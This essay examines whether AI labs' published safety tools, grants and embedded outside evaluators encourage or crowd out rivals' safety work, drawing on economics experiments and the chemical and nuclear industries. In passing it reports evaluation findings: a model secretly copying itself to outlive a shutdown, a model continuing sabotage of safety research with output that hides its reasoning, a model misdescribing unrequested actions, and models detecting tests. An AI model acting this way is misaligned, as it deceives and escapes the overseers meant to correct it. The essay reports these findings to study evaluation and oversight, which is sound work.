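Some safety goods, such as the inspection body that needs all 60 units, achieve nothing until they are complete. Economists study this with collective-risk games, in which players risk losing the money they have kept if their group misses a target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which six players with €40 each had ten rounds to raise €120 between them. Most groups failed, and only about half succeeded even when failure carried a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

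*When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that put 240 people into groups of four, in which two members had £20 each and two had £10. Each group had to raise £30, half of its combined wealth, or face a 50 percent chance of losing its remaining money. Before playing, everyone correctly answered a question about how much an average player would have to give. They then judged, on average, that a fair contribution was £7.50 from a richer player and £4.04 from a poorer one. If everyone had given those amounts, a group would have raised about £23, short of the £30 it needed.

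Many players gave more than they thought was fair, and 75 to 90 percent of groups reached the target, depending on how the experimenters had assigned the wealth. The poorer players made up most of the shortfall. They gave 68 percent of their money in groups that succeeded and 40 percent in groups that failed, while the richer players gave 49 percent in successful groups and 41 percent in failed ones.

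This experiment shows that people's own estimates of their fair shares can add up to too little, even when they know the target and do the arithmetic correctly. That does not refute the fair-share view, which defines fair shares as adding up to the whole burden. But several labs could each sincerely believe they had done their part and still leave the inspection body unfinished. The experiment also shows that the people who make up the shortfall need not be the ones who can best afford it.

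Labs can talk to one another, which often helps groups cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that even minimal communication helped in groups of 3, 7 and 11. But those players also knew their target, and in related experiments cooperation collapsed when players did not know exactly where the dangerous threshold was. Labs face that uncertainty, because nobody knows how much safety work would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

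### Whether companies match their rivals' research

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, followed US companies from 1981 to 2001. A company became more productive when others working on similar technology did more research, because it could learn from them, but it lost value when companies selling to the same customers did more. The learning effect was larger. Bloom and his coauthors estimated that research returned about 55 percent to society but only 21 percent to the company that paid for it.

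They also found signs that a company spends more on research when its direct competitors do. This is some evidence against crowding out, but it is weaker than their main results because rivals often respond to the same new opportunity at the same time. Also, most of this research went into products. A company has to respond to a rival's better product or lose sales, but it can use a test for dangerous abilities that a rival publishes. The finding therefore supports the race to the top mainly for safety work that customers notice and value, such as protection against data leaks.

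### A reputation that companies share

Companies in a dangerous industry often share a reputation because outsiders cannot easily tell a careful company from a careless one. If one has an accident, all of them can lose customers and face stricter laws.

Suppose that a serious accident at any of the three labs would cost each of them $300 million. C could spend $5 million on precautions that lower its own chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precautions would save each lab $3 million on average, or $9 million in total. C would lose a net $2 million by taking them, so it has a reason to skip them. But A and B would gain $6 million between them, so they have a reason to police C. If they can see what C is doing and credibly threaten it with a penalty of more than $2 million, C will take the precautions.

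The race to the top relies on recruits and customers telling A from C, whereas policing is worthwhile because the public and legislators can't tell them apart, or don't try to. If everyone could distinguish the labs perfectly, A might even profit from an accident at C. Real labs probably face a mixture of these conditions, since an engineer choosing an employer knows much more about how labs differ than most voters do.

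A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to look careful without being careful. If the public believes the whole industry has reformed, C benefits even if it has changed nothing.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry faced this problem after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and communication with local people. At first, the US association did not require outside inspections or expel members that ignored the codes.

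King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, so comparing emissions alone would have been biased against the programme. They therefore also compared how fast companies improved, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

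*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, reached the harsher conclusion that plants owned by members released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But the same two researchers found that the programme substantially reduced industrial accidents. A shared reputation could explain both results, since an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while few people notice a gradual change in emissions.

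The programme also seems to have protected its members' reputations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry adopted Responsible Care. Investors apparently thought better of the industry even though the programme's members were not cutting pollution faster than other chemical companies. The spread of safety frameworks among AI companies could similarly reassure the public without making the companies much safer.

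### The nuclear operators' institute

The US nuclear industry built a much stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Before the end of that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every US operator belongs. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and it grades the results. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of the system, takes its title from the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere.

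The grades are confidential, but INPO discusses them with the chief executives as a group, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses are at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's assessments. INPO is itself a safety good that works only with full funding, and the operators solved the free-rider problem by making membership practically unavoidable.

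Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put its criticisms bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The regulator's power to close a plant made the other operators' disapproval much harder to ignore.

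Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply in the years after INPO's founding. The regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience during this period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers can't test INPO the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because there was no comparable group of US operators outside it.

### From these industries to a few large labs

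Frontier AI developers are closer in number to the nuclear operators than to the chemical companies. With so few labs, each can watch the others closely and would notice if one stopped contributing. The leadership experiments also used small groups, mostly of three or four people who stayed together, so their results may apply better to labs than to large groups of strangers.

Competition is the most important difference. Nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly regulated utilities that served separate areas, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A lab that lets a rival's engineers inspect its systems could give away valuable secrets, and a lab that grades its rivals has a reason to grade them harshly. An independent inspector would reduce both problems but would lack some of the detailed knowledge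 that made INPO's visiting teams useful.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the licence that every nuclear operator needed and could lose, so a developer that cares little about the danger can stay out of any safety scheme, or join one and change little, as the weaker members of Responsible Care did.

This evidence suggests that B will cut some work that A has already done but will partly match A on work that is visible and still needed. C will probably do little in response to example alone.

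### Data that would test the question on AI developers

If safety spending at labs A and B rises in the same year, B may have followed A's example, or both may have reacted to a new danger. A good study therefore needs changes at one lab that are unrelated to the danger or to its rivals, such as the sudden departure of a research team or a large gift for a particular kind of work. Researchers could then see whether rivals did more or less of that work over the following year, compared with their other safety research. If other labs can easily use the work, such as a finished safety test, crowding out predicts that rivals would do less of it after the first lab expanded and more after it cut back.

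Labs would have to provide several years of figures on staff and computing power for each type of safety work, separating work that others can use from work on their own products. Records of cancelled projects would be even more useful, because they could show whether a team stopped when a rival published first and whether it then moved to other safety work or to building products.

Recruiting claims are easier to test. Researchers could show engineers pairs of job offers that differ at random in salary and safety practices, and estimate how much pay the engineers would give up to work at a more careful lab. That would measure the recruiting penalty for labs that fall behind on safety, which the race to the top depends on. Keeping the answers secret from the labs would address Mowshowitz's worry that applicants praise a practice to fit in.

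An outside funder could go further and run an experiment, offering a free monitoring tool or a promise to match spending to some safety teams a year before others, in random order. There are too few frontier labs to compare whole companies reliably, but the larger ones have many separate teams. If the teams that received the tool early ran more studies than the rest, the funder would have direct evidence that one developer's work can increase another's.

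## What frontier labs have published, released and funded

Companies that train the most advanced models now publish safety methods, give away testing tools and pay outsiders to do research. This work helps a rival's customers only if the rival can use it and does. The clearest example is the American company Reflection AI's first open-weight model, Beam, which anyone can download, run or alter. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, shows that the company drew heavily on work by OpenAI and Anthropic.

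### Research a rival can use

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model to reason about safety principles before it answers. Reflection gave a model a written safety policy with each request and had it produce several answers with its reasoning. A second model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer read like a recital of the policy. Reflection trained on the results with the policy removed, so the model had to learn the principles instead of looking them up.

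The recipe was free, but Reflection still had to write a policy and collect the requests. In each round it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model fail, and added them to the data for the next round. In Reflection's conversational tests, the finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

Reflection also used tests published by OpenAI researchers, which measure whether a monitor, a second model that reads the first model's output, can tell what the first model is doing. In one test, the prompt includes a planted answer and claims that an authority figure vouches for it, and the monitor has to detect whether the model relied on that answer. For each question, Reflection collected 30 responses with the planted answer and 30 without. It used 18 of each to find the questions on which the planted answer changed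 the model's behaviour, and scored the monitor on the other 12 of each. Reusing the same responses would have favoured questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect. Beam scored about 0.90, against 0.5 to 0.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from Z.ai. Without the published method, Reflection would have had to work out these precautions itself.

Labs also publish findings about their own models, including unflattering ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests run on the model before its April 2026 release, includes results from outside testers. They had the model continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview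 continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its reasoning, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6. Rivals can use a finding like this to check their own models for the same weakness.

### What labs hold back

Anthropic explains in the same system card that it limits what it shares about its internal tests. If the scenarios became public, they could end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise a test and behave better than usual. Blomquist and colleagues' point that developers can share safety tools widely without making them less valuable therefore holds for the software, but a test's scenarios can become less useful once they are public. A lab may protect people better by giving such scenarios in confidence to a few trusted testers.

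The stated reason would also be a convenient excuse for keeping a good test from competitors, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it is sincere. Anthropic has some evidence for it, since in its comparisons Claude models more often mentioned being tested than other companies' models did.

Some information about risks is a club good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, shares such information among its members. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced in 2026 that it planned to include a broader range of outsiders.

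### Tools for testing and filtering

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. For the exercise, Anthropic adapted its auditing agents, AI models that test other models. In October it released Petri, a free tool that works the same way. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and any software the tested model tries to use, and attempts to bring out a behaviour such as deception. A judge model then scores the conversation. The first version came with 111 scenarios, written as instructions to the auditor.

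Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios in January, along with a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves. The filter and more realistic versions of the old scenarios together cut the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested by a median of 47 percent. The added realism also led some models to overlook the opportunity to misbehave, so the scenarios didn't really test them.

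Unlike the exercise with OpenAI, which required both companies' consent, Petri needs only ordinary access to a model, so a lab can use it on rivals that never agreed to take part. Anthropic's January results covered several rivals' models, among which xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would take an action nobody had requested and then misdescribe it when questioned. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that outside researchers also used Petri to evaluate Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lab A can therefore supply some of the testing that C neglects, although only C can repair its model.

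A company that grades its rivals invites suspicion, particularly when its own model ranks near the top, as Claude Opus 4.5 did alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Anthropic had models from three companies judge every conversation. Later in 2026 it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations, so that others would regard the results as neutral. Anthropic says Petri's third version works with Bloom, the company's free tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use.

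Petri depends on a safety good from a public body, the UK's AI Security Institute. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) explains that Petri runs on Inspect, the institute's free testing software. The institute in turn uses Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

OpenAI's main free tool is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for filtering content that it released in late 2025. A company writes its own rules, and the model decides whether a piece of text breaks them and shows its reasoning. OpenAI uses the same approach in its own products. TechInformed reports that the smaller model runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. But checking every message this way can be slow and expensive, and filters trained on many labelled examples still do better on some complex risks. In areas such as biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast models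 to pick out the relevant messages and sends only those to the slower model. A company that wanted the same arrangement would have to set up the first stage itself.

### What Petri leaves a rival to do

Suppose lab C, which has hardly any safety staff, decides to try Petri. C can install it with one command, but also needs access to models that can act as auditor and judge. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation describes 38 ready-made scales for the judge. Reflection's account shows how much work comes after setup.

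To test whether Beam would resist human control, Reflection wrote 16 scenarios of its own. Each gives the model an ordinary job and a chance to weaken some control over itself that the job doesn't require it to touch. Reflection ran each scenario 20 times on every model it tested, for a total of 320 audits per model, each up to 60 turns long. It then dropped any audit in which the model seemed to have detected the test, the setup was faulty, the model never reached the point of decision or the evidence was missing. It counted the remaining audits that the judge scored 7 or higher out of 10.

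Beam never interfered with its own shutdown or with human oversight in these tests. But its rate of "unauthorized persistence", which includes running past an authorised stop and copying itself elsewhere, was 0.3, and every case came from one of the three scenarios testing for it. If similar numbers of audits were kept for each scenario, Beam broke the rules in about nine out of ten runs of that one. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace where the copy could finish, and didn't tell anyone. In its reasoning, Beam usually acknowledged beforehand that this was forbidden.

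Somebody then has to interpret the scores. Reflection reviewed transcripts and concluded that Beam was trying to complete the job, not to preserve itself. It also found that several other models had scored zero on this scenario only because they failed to notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A company that looked only at the scores would have thought those models safer than the test had shown. According to *When No Benchmark Exists*, Petri's developers found that its absolute scores are unstable, though comparisons between models remain informative.

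C's test would also be weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, while Petri 2.0 has 181. Anthropic's internal version can give the tested model a real, isolated computer and copies of Anthropic's own code. Anthropic used two auditors, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails and Mythos Preview itself. It found Mythos Preview far better than earlier models at bringing out worrying behaviour, so a company with a less capable auditor will probably miss some of that behaviour.

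Finally, C has to act on what it finds, because Petri cannot repair a model or delay a launch. Reflection weighed Petri's results alongside other evidence, rated Beam's loss-of-control risk "Limited" under its own framework and released the model. A lab that cared much less about safety could run the same 320 audits, get bad results and launch anyway.

### Adoption by other rivals

Nobody can say how much safety work Reflection would have done without these releases, but it plans to release its own set of safety tests, followed by other research and free tools. Lab B responded the same way in the earlier model when lab A made safety work cheaper.

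Evidence of adoption by other rivals is thin. The organisations that gave OpenAI early feedback on gpt-oss-safeguard were SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord, none of which is a frontier developer. Thinking Machines Lab released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) encouraged users to add a filter themselves and gave Meta's Llama Guard as an example. The card mentions neither Petri nor gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta tested its model Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which came from researchers at the University of Maryland and the company Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Labs may find it easier to adopt a tool that doesn't belong to a competitor, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have given Petri away.

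There is no public evidence that xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek has used Petri or gpt-oss-safeguard. They are among the companies with no safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's count, so they would have the most to gain from other companies' work.

Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, checked the documentation of open-weight models for five kinds of technical safeguard. None of the technical reports they examined mentioned staged release or methods for tracing a model's origin. Developers also generally did not report making safeguards hard to remove or testing whether users could remove them. A company may use a safeguard without reporting it, but it would have little reason to hide that it had adopted free safety work.

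Careful labs also use models from companies that publish little safety research. Z.ai has no safety papers in the institute's count either, yet Reflection used GLM-5.3-Flash to check whether Beam had noticed it was being tested. Reflection also used a jury of three open-weight models, from Moonshot AI, Z.ai and OpenAI, to help grade its biology tests.

### Grants compared with revenue

Labs also fund outside research, though the sums have been small. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists. Its latest round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that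 the UK's AI Security Institute created. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers credits for Tinker, the company's service for customising models. The largest promise is in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026).

| Programme | Who pays | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Over $10 million | Independent research, largely on testing advanced models |
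| The Alignment Project | OpenAI, alongside public, philanthropic and industry donors | $7.5 million from OpenAI; over £27 million in total | Alignment research in fields from cryptography to cognitive science |
| Thinking Machines' grants | Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | Safety research on open-weight models |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | 5 percent of its shares, if stockholders approve | Undecided |

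Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on that November. At that rate, it takes about 78 minutes to bring in $10 million, roughly what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors in three years. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion a year by July. The AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's gift together come to less than 0.02 percent of that annual revenue.

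Revenue overstates what a lab can spare, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter. Most of a lab's safety spending also stays inside the company, so these percentages don't show how much of its fair share the lab has supplied. But lack of money can hardly explain why the outside grants are so small, since Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, about 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

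The new fund could be far larger. For every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth, 5 percent of its shares would be worth $5 billion, and the board could add 2 percent more each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and its main example is helping workers displaced by AI, so this isn't a safety fund. The Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) likewise describes its purpose as supporting nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* notes that nobody has decided who will receive the money or how the fund will be governed. Until some of the money pays for safety research, tests or oversight, the pledge should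 not count towards Anthropic's share of safety goods.

### Research that also improves products

Much of the safety research that labs publish also helps them sell models. Anthropic says that its work on safety and interpretability has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit, which is why it keeps that work inside the company. Reflection's safety training was meant to make Beam refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In an early test, using a larger model to teach safe behaviour nearly halved needless refusals, but refusals of harmful requests became slightly less reliable. A critic could fairly say that some of this is product development, and that publishing it speeds up the whole field.

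But commercial value is also what would lead a lab like C to adopt a method, as with cheap solar panels.

The objection is stronger when the same skill serves both attack and defence. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Thinking Machines proposes that researchers train a model in defensive skills, then measure how much better it becomes at defence and at attack. They would also have to check that any gap between the two persists when an attacker tries to draw out the dangerous skill. These measurements would give a lab a much better basis for deciding what to publish than the label "safety research".

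Profit from safety research also affects what a lab owes. Suppose A spends $20 million on safety research that brings in $15 million of extra profit. The public gets the full benefit of the research, so all of it should count towards A's 20 units. But A has sacrificed only $5 million, so it can't complain of a $20 million burden, and it could be required to give more before reaching a limit on sacrifice such as Murphy's.

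### Releases that help attackers

Attackers can read papers and use free tools as easily as anyone else. They can run a program that finds ways to make a model misbehave, and if they have a copy of a safety filter, they can practise evading it in private. Mistakes can also be permanent, and Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. It proposes releasing models in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports.

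Labs can lower the risk by leaving out the most dangerous material. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it concluded that its earlier estimates of the worst an attacker could do with the underlying models still applied. The experts who wrote a scoring scheme for Reflection's bioweapons test omitted several key items so that the scheme could not serve as a guide.

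The benefits of releasing a tool like Petri probably outweigh the risk. Determined attackers already probe models by hand, while a developer that has never tested its model may not know what it will do. The balance is worse when A publishes a specific flaw in C's model and C ignores it, because then only attackers use the information. If attackers could exploit the flaw, A should tell C privately first and give C time to fix it.

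### Publicity

Anthropic announced its pledge of shares while it was preparing to go public and opinion was turning against AI, as Rao (2026) points out in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. A cynic could see the pledge, like most free tools and grants, as advertising.

A test protects people no less if its supplier wanted good press. On the race-to-the-top view, publicity is even part of the mechanism. The danger is that a lab will favour work that makes a good announcement over work that people need. Petri is mildly reassuring because Anthropic kept improving it after the launch and then gave up control of it, along with some of the credit for later versions. The pledge of shares drew headlines before anyone had chosen a recipient, so a fair judgement of it must wait for the payments.

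### Who chooses the questions

A lab that funds outside research can influence what the field studies. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an essay by the ARM Fund, argues that labs favour problems that suit their strengths and may prefer solutions that improve their finances. The essay, written soon after the AI Safety Fund was announced, criticises that fund for concentrating on tests for dangerous abilities while industry largely neglected work such as alignment theory and interpretability research on small models. The ARM Fund is an independent funder, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

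The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants supports part of the complaint. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, money would go only to projects studying deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. That rule excludes theory and makes grantees depend on the products of the companies that fund them. Independent administrators ran the fund until they closed down in 2025, and the Forum, the labs' own association, now manages it. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that target urgent problems.

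Thinking Machines' credits have a similar effect, since recipients must do their work on the company's own service. The company also lists topics it finds promising, but says the list is deliberately incomplete and that it welcomes other proposals.

A funder can still have good reasons to be selective. Labs know which problems arise in practice, and many of the most useful experiments require the newest models. The AI Safety Fund's later grants also cover a wider range of topics than the critics might have expected, including a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents.

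OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is the best answer to the objection. The institute had already set up the fund and had experts review the proposals, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection. The gift pays for more of the projects that reviewers had approved. The fund's topics include computational complexity and game theory, which have no obvious connection to any lab's next product.

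OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds. Even if the money comes without conditions, researchers who hope for another round of funding may hesitate to criticise OpenAI. A lab could reduce that pressure by committing its money several years in advance, so that it could not withdraw support if a fund's grantees embarrassed it.

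## Whether developers should pay their own evaluators

A lab that funds outside research may influence which questions researchers ask. The problem is worse when it funds an external evaluator, because the lab is paying for a judgement on itself and the evaluator may come to depend on it. But good evaluators need expensive staff and have few other sources of money, so there may be too little scrutiny if careful labs refuse to pay.

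OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in free use of its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result. But the contract terms it published required assessors, including those who took no money, to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information.

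When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Why evaluators wanted to move inside

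Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which a tester can't learn by questioning the model.

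Apollo's example is an incident from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), their employee-like access lets them watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its use, and talk to staff directly.

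### From September's promises to October's dismissals

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and named METR as one possibility. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators.

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, but neither source of funding exists yet.

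On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

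Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts whether the researchers mishandled secrets. But an embedded evaluator needs employees to volunteer what they know. If staff start to believe they could lose their jobs over an unguarded conversation with METR, the evaluator will learn less, even if OpenAI was right to fire these three.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR sent six people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants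 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

METR's first report under these terms came out on 5 November, though some of its staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, before Amodei made the commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team held around fifteen interviews and had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

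A company might have preferred to announce this news itself, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, so readers can tell if the findings rest on evidence they cannot see. In June, METR had no such written right with OpenAI, only an informal understanding about the purpose of OpenAI's review.

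### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside AI models. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

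*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo project in which a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

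In a six-week pilot beginning in early December, Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond what the two sides agreed. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

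That restriction removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators, since the argument for embedding them is largely that models can be dangerous before they are released.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, and will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

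Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

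By early December the arrangement with Apollo was in trouble. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits on its access could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models would act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

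These months give the race-to-the-top view some support. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example within days, and two months later it voluntarily signed agreements. But it is much easier for a rival to match the announcement than the practice, and OpenAI adopted a weaker version in which it kept more control over what evaluators could see.

### Where the evaluators' money comes from

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, meaning they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement most easily. It relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

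Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic plans to invest $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, and Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so losing the contract would barely affect its finances. But Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it advises businesses that want to adopt AI. A damning report on Claude could embarrass the part of Accenture that builds on it, so the company may have a considerable stake in the findings even if it is financially independent of Anthropic.

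Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and a place to work. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows paid evaluation work if Transluce discloses it, but Transluce had done none when it last updated the policy. In 2025 it received no money from AI companies, but 32 percent of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from donations by OpenAI employees.

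The donors attached no conditions, but people who work at an AI company often hold much of their wealth in its shares, so their donations could bias Transluce in that company's favor. The larger donations could also bias Transluce against OpenAI, since a harsh report on OpenAI might help the company where most of these donors work. Transluce may resist both pressures, and publishing the percentages at least lets readers judge.

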